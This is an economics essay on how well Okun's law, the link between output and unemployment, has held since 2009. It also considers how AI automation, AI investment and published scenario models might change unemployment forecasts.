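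The usual relationship between output and unemployment also failed to hold in 2009. *Okun's Law and the Unemployment Surprise of 2009* (Daly and Hobijn, San Francisco Fed, 2010) shows that output was nearly flat that year while its trend rose by 3 percent. With two points of output to one of unemployment, the unemployment rate should have risen by 1.5 points, but it rose by 3. People were leaving the labour force, which lowers measured unemployment, and employers were cutting hours per worker about as much as usual, which limits layoffs, so neither explained the gap. But output per hour grew so fast that firms produced nearly the same amount with far fewer people. Some of this growth was probably temporary, as firms let their least productive workers go and the rest worked harder. Romer admitted in 2010 that economists did not fully understand why employers had cut so deeply.

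Unemployment forecasts for 2009 and 2023 were wrong in opposite directions. Economists had expected unemployment of 7.8 percent in 2009, but it was heading for at least 9.3 percent, according to The Week's *The jobless recovery has begun* (2009). Output was coming in at $11.4 trillion, 1.1 percent below the $11.53 trillion the Obama administration had forecast. The table applies a coefficient of −0.4 to that shortfall and to the Fed's output error for 2023. The split of the 2009 unemployment error is approximate because the unemployment and output forecasts came from different people.

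| | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output compared with forecast | 1.1% lower | 2.6% higher |
| Unemployment compared with forecast | 1.5 points higher | 0.8 points lower |
| Part that output explains | 0.5 points higher | 1.0 points lower |
| Remainder | 1.0 points higher | 0.2 points higher |

A better growth forecast would have removed nearly all of the error in unemployment forecasts in 2023, but only about a third of the error in 2009. Even a forecaster who knew the exact path of output in 2009 would have predicted too little unemployment.

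Later data revisions softened this verdict. The San Francisco Fed's *Interpreting Deviations from Okun's Law* (2014) used data as they stood at the end of 2013. These showed that output per working-age person fell by almost 4 percent over the year to the end of 2008, while the March 2009 figures had shown a fall of less than 2 percent. In the revised data, output and unemployment followed a path much like the one after the 1973 recession. Employers reacted late in both cases, so unemployment and growth traced a loop around the average line instead of moving along it. The law therefore holds up better as a description of history than as a forecasting tool, because forecasters have to work with the first figures and before the loop is complete.

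### Inflation after 2009

The Phillips curve also failed in those years, predicting a much larger fall in inflation than occurred. From late 2009 to the end of 2011, unemployment was 4 points or more above its estimated pre-recession natural rate. With b at 0.4 and adaptive expectations, the curve implies that this much slack lowers inflation by at least 1.6 points a year, so prices should have been falling by 2011. Instead, core inflation stayed between about 1 and 2 percent.

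Economists' later forecasts depended on whether they attributed this to anchored expectations or to a flatter Phillips curve. In 2022, an economist who had flattened the curve to fit 2011 without also assuming anchored expectations would have been even more pessimistic than one who had left it unchanged.

### Were the recoveries jobless?

Employment recovered so slowly after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 that economists spoke of "jobless recoveries". They began to suspect that growth no longer created jobs as it once had. In 2010, Robert Gordon of Northwestern University titled a paper "The Demise of Okun's Law".

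Ball and colleagues think the suspicion is mostly mistaken, because slow output growth largely explains the weak job growth in these recoveries. In the first year of the eight recoveries between 1945 and 1990, output grew by an average of 7.6 percent and employment by 2.6 percent. In the next three recoveries, output grew by 2.6 percent and employment fell by 0.1 percent. In the 1990s and early 2000s, employment almost exactly matched what their equation predicted from output. After 2009 it was 0.7 to 0.9 percent below the prediction for three quarters, which is not far outside the equation's usual error of about 0.5 percent. On this account, forecasters who were surprised by the missing jobs had expected a boom in output like the one in 1983, which did not happen.

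They argue more broadly that the law has held up since 1948. The gap version explains 87 percent of the variation in quarterly unemployment around its trend. Re-estimating Okun's own specification with half a century of additional data gives a coefficient of −0.29, close to his −0.30. They do find that the total effect of a point of output on unemployment was −0.48 up to 2003 and −0.78 afterwards, but letting it change raises the explained share only from 87 to 89 percent.

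That change in the coefficient matters to forecasters when output is far below potential. With output 4 percent below potential, the first coefficient gives 1.9 points of extra unemployment and the second gives 3.1, though in most quarters output is close enough to potential that either will do. Even the fixed equation fitted to the whole period, including the recession, explains only 4.3 of the 5.5 points by which unemployment rose between the end of 2006 and the end of 2009. The 87 percent also partly reflects hindsight. Ball and colleagues estimate potential output and the natural rate as smooth trends through all the data, including the years after the quarter they are explaining, which a forecaster would not have. They acknowledge that a long slump can pull those trends toward itself.

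Gordon focuses on hours worked, which respond much more strongly to output after 1986 than before. He attributes this to workers' weaker bargaining power, employers' use of part-time work and a labour market that the internet has made more flexible. Ball and colleagues also find a larger coefficient in recent decades, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether to call the change a breakdown.

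Ball and colleagues accept without reservation that unemployment deviated from Okun's law between the end of 2011 and the end of 2014. Their output gap widened by about 2 points, which should have raised unemployment slightly. Instead, the unemployment gap shrank by almost 3 points. Employment had not recovered relative to its old trend, but people had left the labour force. Its share of the adult population fell from 66 percent in late 2008 to 63 percent in late 2014, further than official forecasters had expected. The law had predicted too little unemployment in 2009. Five years later it predicted too much, although the shortage of jobs was about as bad as before.

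### The Cleveland Fed's test

By 2025 Okun's law seemed to have failed again. In a Cleveland Fed study, Jacobs and Krolikowski estimate a coefficient of −0.067 per point of annualised quarterly growth for 1948 to 2022, but +0.036 for the thirteen quarters from mid-2022 to the third quarter of 2025. Taken at face value, the positive coefficient means that faster growth now went with rising unemployment. They also re-estimated the coefficient for every three-year window since 1948. It drifted toward zero in past expansions, and sometimes above it, but never as far above as in some of the recent windows.

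The anomaly disappeared in the fuller equation that forecasters prefer. In this equation, the change in unemployment depends on output growth in the current and two previous quarters and on the two previous changes in unemployment. Its recent errors are small and in line with its past ones, partly because it allows weak output in early 2025 to raise unemployment later in the year. A version based on gaps makes larger errors, though still within the historical range.

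The miss is much smaller with an earlier starting date, which supports their reading. With the 1.8 percent growth that Fed officials considered sustainable and a coefficient of −0.4, Okun's law implies that unemployment should have fallen by 0.8 points over 2023 and 2024. It rose by 0.5 points, so the law missed by 1.3 points. If the period starts a year earlier, to include the unexplained drop in unemployment in 2022, the law implies a fall of about 0.4 points over three years, and unemployment fell by 0.1 points.

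The test is easier to pass than it looks, however. An equation that includes past changes in unemployment will predict that a slow rise continues, whatever is causing it, so it can be nearly right every quarter while output explains less and less of the change. A quarterly error of 0.1 points is unremarkable, but thirteen in a row with the same sign would add up to 1.3 points. Jacobs and Krolikowski have shown that the recent quarters are not unusual, but that is not enough to support a forecast several years ahead.

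### The jobless boom of 2025

In February 2026, forecasters expected official data to show that the US economy grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, according to Saraiva and Curran's *Unprecedented 'Jobless Boom' Tests Limits of U.S. Economic Expansion* (2026). Employers added only 181,000 jobs that year (about 15,000 a month), compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Growth without hiring had followed earlier recessions, notably in the early 2000s, but this was the first time since the Second World War that it happened without a recession.

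Slow job growth need not raise unemployment if the labour force is hardly growing. The break-even rate is the number of jobs an economy must add each month to hold unemployment steady. If a labour force of 170 million grows 1 percent a year, it gains 1.7 million people. Holding unemployment at 4.4 percent means employing 95.6 percent of them, which takes about 135,000 new jobs a month. If the labour force stops growing, the break-even rate is zero. In *Top analyst warns the economy is figuring out how to grow without*, Ma (2026) cites an estimate by Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics that the rate is now close to zero, because the native-born population is ageing and net immigration has fallen from more than 3 million a year to perhaps 160,000. Pearce expected that fewer than 40,000 new jobs a month would hold unemployment steady in 2026.

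The break-even rate for 2025 itself was probably higher. Unemployment rose from 4.0 to 4.4 percent over the year, and keeping it at 4.0 would have taken roughly 680,000 more people in work, or 57,000 a month. Adding that to the 15,000 jobs a month that employers added puts the break-even rate at around 70,000. This estimate is rough because the government counts jobs and unemployed people in separate surveys, and it has heavily revised the job count, which originally showed 584,000 new jobs for 2025.

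A shrinking supply of workers explains why so few new jobs did so little harm, but it makes the error in Okun's law larger. With growth of 2.7 percent, the law implies that unemployment should have fallen by about 0.4 points in 2025, but it rose by 0.4. When the labour force grows more slowly, less output growth is needed to hold unemployment steady, so the law implies an even larger fall. Either unemployment was catching up with earlier weakness, as the Cleveland Fed's lags suggest, or output per worker was growing faster than the 1.8 percent benchmark allows. Powell favoured the second explanation, a productivity pickup that began five or six years earlier, before companies had large language models to use. If he was right, Okun's law, as in 2009, predicted too little unemployment in 2025, two years after the Fed had forecast too much.

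## Does an AI shock move output and unemployment the way a downturn does?

In a downturn, firms sell less and need fewer workers, so output and employment fall together. AI can let a firm sell at least as much as before with fewer people. Economists estimated Okun's coefficient from decades in which unemployment rose mostly because sales had dropped. Applying it to AI assumes that automation changes output and employment in the same proportions as a downturn does, and the theory of automation gives little reason to expect that.

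### What automation does to tasks

Many economists start from a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks. A firm gives each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. When AI can do more tasks cheaply, workers lose those tasks, which is the displacement effect. The firm's costs also fall. If its prices fall too, customers buy more and the firm needs more of the work that people still do, which is the productivity effect.

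Over a longer period, firms also create new tasks for people, which is called the reinstatement effect. Fed governor Lisa Cook noted in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026) that about 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. But a new occupation may take years to appear, while a firm can drop a task as soon as the software works. Cook warned that displacement may come before job creation and raise unemployment in the meantime.

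Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the framework to estimate how much AI will add to output. Under a version of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, the economy's productivity gain is

share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu used an estimate that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI in about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments with call-centre staff and writers suggested that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is about 57 percent of the cost of such tasks, so the average cost saving is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year.

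The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that consultants, analysts and managers were 81 percent more productive with AI. It assumes that better models will cut the time per task by a further 8 percent a year, which raises the advantage to 175 percent by the middle of the decade. It then treats all 19.9 percent of tasks as affected and gets 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9 percent, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

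Part of that difference comes from a mistake. The study used a 175 percent productivity increase as the cost saving in the formula, but no cost can fall by more than 100 percent. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive needs 64 percent less time for the same work, and using that figure gives a gain of 7.2 percent. This is still about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, mostly because the study counts four times as many tasks as affected.

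Neither estimate measures the effect on jobs, because the formula holds employment fixed and calculates the extra output an economy gets from the same amount of labour and capital.

### One occupation

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 20 percent in an occupation such as bookkeeping, wages are the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. The price then falls by a sixth. The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales are multiplied by 1.2^ε, and since each worker now does 1.2 times as much, employment is multiplied by 1.2^(ε−1).

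| Elasticity of demand | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | −9% |
| 1 | +20% | no change |
| 1.5 | +31% | +10% |

Output rises in every row. In the top row it rises while bookkeepers lose their jobs.

The example's assumptions favor employment. If wages are only 57 percent of costs, the same improvement lowers the price by 9.5 percent instead of 17. Employment then falls by about 3 percent even with an elasticity of 1.5, and the elasticity has to exceed about 1.8 for the occupation to grow. If firms face little competition and keep their prices unchanged, sales do not change and a sixth of the jobs disappear.

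The top row also shows why economists expect displaced workers to find other jobs eventually. Customers buy 10 percent more bookkeeping at a 17 percent lower price, so they spend 9 percent less in total. The money they save equals the wages of the bookkeepers who lost their jobs. If customers spend it on other things, the firms that sell them will have enough revenue to hire the same number of people at the same pay. The calculation leaves out how long that takes and whether former bookkeepers can do the new jobs.

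### The sign problem

Suppose AI raises output growth to 15 percent in a single year. With trend growth of 2 percent and a coefficient of −0.5, the growth form of Okun's law gives

Δu = −0.5 × (15 − 2) = −6.5

Unemployment was 4.2 percent in July 2026, according to *Navigating economic shocks* (2026) by the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson. Okun's law therefore implies a rate of −2.3 percent.

In the growth form, growth above trend can never raise unemployment. The gap form avoids this absurdity but gives no useful answer either. If AI raises potential output as much as actual output, the output gap stays the same, and so does unemployment. In this form, unemployment can rise only if potential output grows even faster than actual output or if the natural rate of unemployment rises. Forecasters can't observe potential output or the natural rate, so they would have to assume one of these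 changes, which in effect means assuming the answer.

The forecaster lacks a separate figure for output per worker. Output is employment multiplied by output per worker, so the same 15 percent growth in output can go with very different numbers of jobs. If output per worker rises by 20 percent, employment falls by 4 percent, and with an unchanged labour force unemployment rises from 4.2 to 8.2 percent. If output per worker rises by 12 percent, unemployment falls to 1.6 percent. A forecast based on Okun's coefficient skips this calculation and assumes that firms will respond as they have, on average, to past changes in demand. The United States had a mild version of this problem in 2009, when output per hour jumped and unemployment rose twice as much as Okun's law implied.

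Cook said that in a productivity boom, growth could remain strong while labour market turmoil raises unemployment, and that the higher unemployment might not mean more slack in the economy. Another Fed governor, Michael Barr, explained in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) how this could happen. If AI shifts demand toward skills that many workers lack, they stay unemployed longer while they retrain, and the natural rate of unemployment rises. The natural rate could also fall if AI moves the workforce toward groups with low unemployment, such as college graduates.

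Jefferson cites the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 4.4 percent for the natural rate. Suppose AI raised it to 6.4 percent and actual unemployment followed. Under Okun's law, the output gap would be zero. But a forecaster who still believed the natural rate was 4.4 percent would conclude that output was 4 percent below potential and that the Fed should cut interest rates. Policymakers made the same mistake about the natural rate in the 1970s.

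In at least one formal model, the same AI shock can raise both output and unemployment. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), AI unexpectedly takes over more entry-level tasks. Output jumps, partly because some experts can now produce profitably who could not before. Growth is then permanently slower, because it depends on the range of tasks that people still perform. If that range shrinks far enough, growth stops and some novices cannot find work. A forecaster using Okun's law would expect the jump in output to lower unemployment that year, when novices might already be losing their jobs.

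### AI as a source of demand

Most of AI's visible effect on the economy so far has come from building it. In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent and business investment at 12.7 percent, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Investment in information processing equipment grew by 37.4 percent. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) describes an estimate that AI accounts for about a third of US growth.

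Jefferson expects AI to raise both demand and supply, and thinks the effect on inflation depends on which rises first. Recent price increases suggest that demand did. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had long been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, according to Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). In May, Cook pointed to higher prices for chips, software, electricity and construction labour, according to Axios's *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

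Evidence of a supply effect is weaker. Productivity grew an average of 2.3 percent a year over the six years to the autumn of 2025, against a long-run average of 2.2 percent, according to the Cleveland Fed study of Okun's law. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president calls the data inconclusive on whether the economy has entered a period of faster productivity growth.

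AI investment adds less to demand for US output than the total spent. When an American company buys an imported chip, the purchase counts as investment, but statisticians subtract it again as an import, so it adds nothing to US output. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out data centres and power stations, which have to be built in the United States.

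AI investment also crowds out other projects. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres squeezed out home building, which shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. The Minneapolis Fed finds that total investment has not increased as one might expect. But AI also raises demand by lifting share prices, and Baker attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to those gains.

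For now, AI affects output and jobs mostly through spending that creates work, as Okun's law describes. Recent data are therefore a poor guide to what will happen when many firms replace staff with AI. An Okun coefficient estimated on data from 2023 to 2026 would mostly reflect data-centre construction and shareholders' spending.

If the same spending stopped, it could cause an ordinary recession. Baker thinks the economy is vulnerable to a collapse of what he calls the AI bubble, and companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans by the spring of 2026. Suppose AI investment worth 2 percent of GDP disappeared, and half of it had gone on imports. Output would fall by about 1 percent directly, and with an Okun coefficient of −0.4, unemployment would rise by 0.4 points. Falling share prices would raise it further by cutting consumption. Okun's law should work about as well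 here as in other recessions, but the job losses would come from investors' disappointment with AI rather than from AI replacing workers.

### Lost spending by displaced workers

AI could also reduce demand by succeeding. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of N identical firms, each of which decides what share of its tasks to automate. Workers spend a share λ of their wage w on the industry's goods. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their income from new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry sales of

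ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

With λ at 0.5 and η at 0.3, the industry loses 35 cents of sales for every dollar of wages that automation eliminates. In an industry of N firms, the firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. So every firm automates more than is best for the industry, even if all of them foresee the result.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven firms, in which AI costs 30 percent of a wage and each further task is harder to automate. Under their formulas, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, while 35 percent would maximise the firms' combined profits. Workers and owners are both worse off than they would be with less automation.

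This model needs one more assumption to produce a recession. In the basic version, a task yields the same output whether a person or a machine does it, and prices fall until everything sells, so output stays the same while workers lose their jobs. With output and its trend unchanged, Okun's law implies no rise in unemployment. Lost spending causes an ordinary downturn only if firms respond to weak sales by cutting production instead of prices. Firms often do this in the short run, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not model it.

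Their result also depends on what happens to income after the layoffs. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry and that wages do not change. Relaxing either assumption reduces the excess automation but usually does not eliminate it. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, so that η is above 1, each layoff adds to demand and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that building data centres and power plants could provide such jobs, but they doubt this would be the general case, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

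### Why the link might survive

Someone who accepts all of this could still expect Okun's law to forecast well, because AI may change the economy slowly. The steady-state formula for unemployment, u = s/(s + f), shows how much speed matters. If 1.1 percent of workers leave or lose their jobs each month (s) and 25 percent of the unemployed find one (f), unemployment is 4.2 percent. Now suppose AI eliminates a tenth of all jobs while new jobs appear elsewhere.

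If AI eliminates about 10 percent of jobs over ten years, the monthly separation rate rises by 0.08 percentage points and unemployment reaches 4.5 percent. If the same losses happen in one year, the separation rate rises by 0.83 points and unemployment reaches 7.2 percent. If the job-finding rate also drops to 15 percent in that case, because displaced workers aren't suited to the new jobs, unemployment reaches 11.4 percent.

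Spread over ten years, AI's effect is too small to distinguish from the usual errors of Okun's law. The law would hold because ordinary turnover had hidden the effect, so forecasters could learn nothing from that about what a faster change would do. Barr expects slow adoption to help in other ways too. Students can see which skills will be in demand before they choose a course, and in a New York Fed survey many firms planned to retrain workers instead of laying them off.

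Adoption may not stay slow, however. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model firms in which people and AI agents work together, and separate how good an agent is at its tasks from how well it coordinates with others. In their example, output per worker is highest in a firm of

1.75/(1 − y) − 1

workers, where y measures coordination. Human specialists have a y of 0.75, so their best firm has 6 members. At 0.9 the best size is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once y reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and a giant firm staffed by AI can drive the others out of business.

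Employment changes gradually while AI replaces people inside mixed firms, and suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones. A steady improvement in AI can therefore have modest effects for years and a very large one soon afterwards, and data from those years would give little warning. Imas and colleagues describe these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts. They think current AI models still coordinate poorly, which would explain why employment has changed so little. Whether and when AI firms will outcompete human ones is an open empirical question.

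Another argument for the law is that demand recovers. Barr points out that computers now do many of the tasks people did in the 1950s, yet unemployment is similar and a larger share of adults is in the labour force. This is strong evidence that past technologies did not cause permanent mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about any particular five-year period. Research cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas finds that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

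Central banks could also respond by cutting interest rates. If displaced workers spend less and firms cut production, unemployment rises while inflation falls, and Jefferson explains that lower rates then help the Fed pursue both of its goals. But the Fed has limited room to cut, since its policy rate was between 3.5 and 3.75 percent in July 2026. In the FRB/US model, each point of a temporary rate cut lowers unemployment by 0.2 points, so a cut to zero would offset a rise in unemployment of roughly 0.7 points.

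Cook warns that if AI raises unemployment without creating slack, the Fed may be unable to reduce it with lower rates unless it accepts higher inflation. She suggests that education and workforce policy may be better suited to the problem. The Fed could not reliably judge from inflation whether the economy had slack, because productivity gains from AI can lower prices even when spending is strong.

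## What do current models and experts forecast for unemployment under AI?

Published figures for US unemployment under AI by 2030 range from 3.9 percent, about today's level, to 20 percent. Part of that range comes from different expectations about AI, and much of the rest comes from different assumptions about how quickly people who lose their jobs find new ones, how far wages fall, and whether people without work keep looking for it.

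The most detailed figures come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published the paper through its Anthropic Institute. They start from the same task framework as Acemoglu but extend it to unemployment, whereas he held employment fixed.

### From AI's abilities to lost jobs

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only these occupations. The other 38 percent work in all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. Five numbers describe AI, and two more describe how easily workers move between the groups.

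| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
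| Weight on job search outside one's own group (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of unfilled need that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and firms use it for 40 percent of those, so it is used in 12 percent of the economy's tasks. AI does three-quarters of these alone, which takes 9 percent of tasks away from people. One new task appears for every four that AI takes over, so the net loss is 6.75 percent of tasks.

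AI also frees some labour in the tasks where it only assists. Firms buy more of a task as it gets cheaper, and Korinek and colleagues assume that these extra purchases use up half of the time saved. The approximate number of workers who have to move, as a share of employment in the other occupations, is then

(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)mda

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and a is the productivity gain in logarithms (0.45 in this scenario). The second term adds 0.7 points, which makes 7.4 percent, or 7.9 percent with the exact version of the formula. Demand for the work AI cannot do grows as the economy gets richer, so the other occupations eventually need that many more people. The cognitive group is larger, so the same number of people is only 4.8 percent of its jobs. In the extreme scenario, the other occupations need 39 percent more workers and the cognitive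 ones 23 percent fewer.

The size of AI's productivity gain strongly affects output but hardly affects how far cognitive jobs must fall. If the gain were half as large in logarithms in the extreme scenario, the economy's productivity gain would also be about half as large, but cognitive jobs would still have to fall by 23 percent. Displacement depends on how much of the work AI takes over and what new tasks people get. With one new task for every two automated, as in the modest scenario, the required fall shrinks from 23 to 10 percent.

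### From lost jobs to unemployment

In the model, two things delay workers' moves. The first is that cognitive wages fall slowly. Some wage is always low enough for firms to keep everyone, but Korinek and colleagues assume that the actual wage closes only half of the gap to it each year. Firms do not replace workers who quit, and they lay off any others they do not want at the going wage.

The second reason is that changing occupation is hard. Unemployed people look for work in both groups, but their search outside their old group is scaled down by a factor μ. Korinek and colleagues estimate μ from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, for 2010 to 2019. Of the people from cognitive occupations who found a job, 19 percent moved to the other group (odds of 0.23), while 11 percent moved in the other direction (odds of 0.12). Multiplying the two odds cancels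 out the difference in how much each group was hiring, and the square root of the product gives a μ of 0.17.

The modest scenario uses that figure. The other two use lower figures for two reasons. Unemployed managers and professionals cross over 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. And if a large part of the cognitive workforce were searching at once, there would not yet be enough jobs for them all. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody can estimate the right value yet, because AI has not displaced enough people.

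Each month, a matching function calculates hires from the numbers of job searchers and openings, and the model counts how many people are working and how many are not. These are the results at the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
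| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario has more than five times the job losses of the substantial one, but ten times the rise in unemployment. Cognitive jobs employ about 60 percent of the labour force. In the substantial scenario, 3.9 percent of these jobs are lost, which displaces 2.3 percent of the labour force. Unemployment rises by 0.8 points, so about two-thirds of the displaced workers have found other jobs by 2030. In the extreme scenario, 21.5 percent of cognitive jobs are lost, which displaces 12.9 percent of the labour force. Unemployment rises by 8.1 points, so little more than a third of the displaced workers have found other jobs.

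Output and unemployment rise together in all three scenarios, which is the opposite of Okun's law. Even with the sign reversed, no single coefficient would fit all three, because each extra percent of GDP comes with 0.06 percentage points more unemployment in the modest scenario, 0.10 in the substantial one and 0.25 in the extreme one.

### The wage assumption

Whether workers face lower pay or unemployment depends on how fast wages for cognitive work fall. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with these wages falling at different speeds and kept the assumptions about AI the same.

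| Share of the wage gap left after a year | GDP, compared with no AI | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +36.6% | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| 50% (their choice) | +32.4% | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| 75% | +30.5% | −2.9% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +29.2% | +2.8% | 15.2% |

Depending on how rigid wages are assumed to be, the same AI leaves unemployment in 2030 anywhere from below its normal level to well above any annual rate since the Second World War. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for wage rigidity. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests a value near 90 percent. But pay for new hires follows productivity closely, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically take losses of 10 to 20 percent, which suggests a much lower value. They chose 50 percent because they think wages do fall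 when a shock is large, visible and permanent, as when pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020.

The same test hardly changes the substantial scenario, where unemployment rises from 4.6 to 5.2 percent at the stickiest wage. Few people have to move in that scenario, so how they move matters less. The 4.6 percent figure therefore depends mainly on the assumptions about AI, while the 11.9 percent figure also depends on the labour market.

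### Where the assumptions about AI come from

Korinek and colleagues base their starting values for mid-2026 on data and choose their values for 2030. The estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks today comes from records of how people use Claude at work, with assistance counted as half. This is a proxy, since Claude is only one of several AI assistants. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues set adoption at 10 percent because firms that use AI apply it to only some of their work. Their low, middle and high values for 2030 come from published ratings of which tasks AI could do, a measure of AI exposure.

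The share of work that AI does alone also comes from Anthropic's data. About half of the conversations in its chat product look like delegation, as does about three-quarters of the use by companies that connect to Claude through their own software. The extreme scenario sets this share at 90 percent, which assumes that AI agents are the norm. The figure for new tasks comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which did not happen in either period.

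The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation. They were not asked to forecast unemployment. Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model and got a median unemployment rate of 4.6 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results fell between about 4 and 6 percent.

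The public expects AI to be more capable than the substantial scenario assumes, affecting 44 percent of tasks instead of 30. But the median respondent expects AI to do only about half of its work alone, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The results also match partly because the survey did not cover new tasks or wage flexibility, so Korinek and colleagues took those values from the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions.

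### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's omissions make its unemployment figures too low. It has no business cycle and no way for lost wages to reduce spending, so it cannot produce the loop that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. It also leaves out financial crises and robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Cognitive workers who move to a new occupation immediately earn the going wage there, with no wage loss for missing skills or experience.

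The model also omits people leaving the labour force, which makes its unemployment rate too high by the government's measure. It assumes that everyone who loses a job either finds another or keeps looking. In reality many would stop looking, as Americans did after 2009, and would no longer count as unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues also leave out the demand created by building data centres, although that is the main way AI has affected the economy so far. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of their work with adjustable assumptions, reports that several economists who read a draft asked for this to be clearer. Some of them doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understates what the data already show.

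Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful, and perhaps also that the disruption will be manageable. Either interest could affect which values the company chose for 2030 and which three scenarios it published. The equations are less likely to be affected, because they are public and mostly standard. The modest scenario adds only slightly more to GDP than Acemoglu's estimate, so the low end of the range is not tilted toward large effects. But the company's economists chose the middle value, labeled "substantial," and readers can easily mistake a middle value for the most likely one.

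Charles Jones, the paper's second author, is one of three leaders of the AI task force that the Fed set up in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists him as a Stanford professor on leave at Anthropic. All three leaders have direct financial ties to the AI industry, according to the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026).

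### When AI applies for jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for the same vacancies. It has 300 workers and 25 firms, each starting with 8 jobs. A person typically finds one opening at a time, while an AI system applies to five every period, and there are always more AI applicants. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. They also replace a human employee with AI if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing, which is two periods' wages.

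| Cost of AI, relative to the human wage | Saving over 12 periods, in wages | Dismissals | Positions with AI | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6 | 22 | 312 | 4.1 points |
| 80% | 2.4 | 22 | 297 | 7.0 points |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0 | 290 | 7.5 points |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 277 | 9.2 points |

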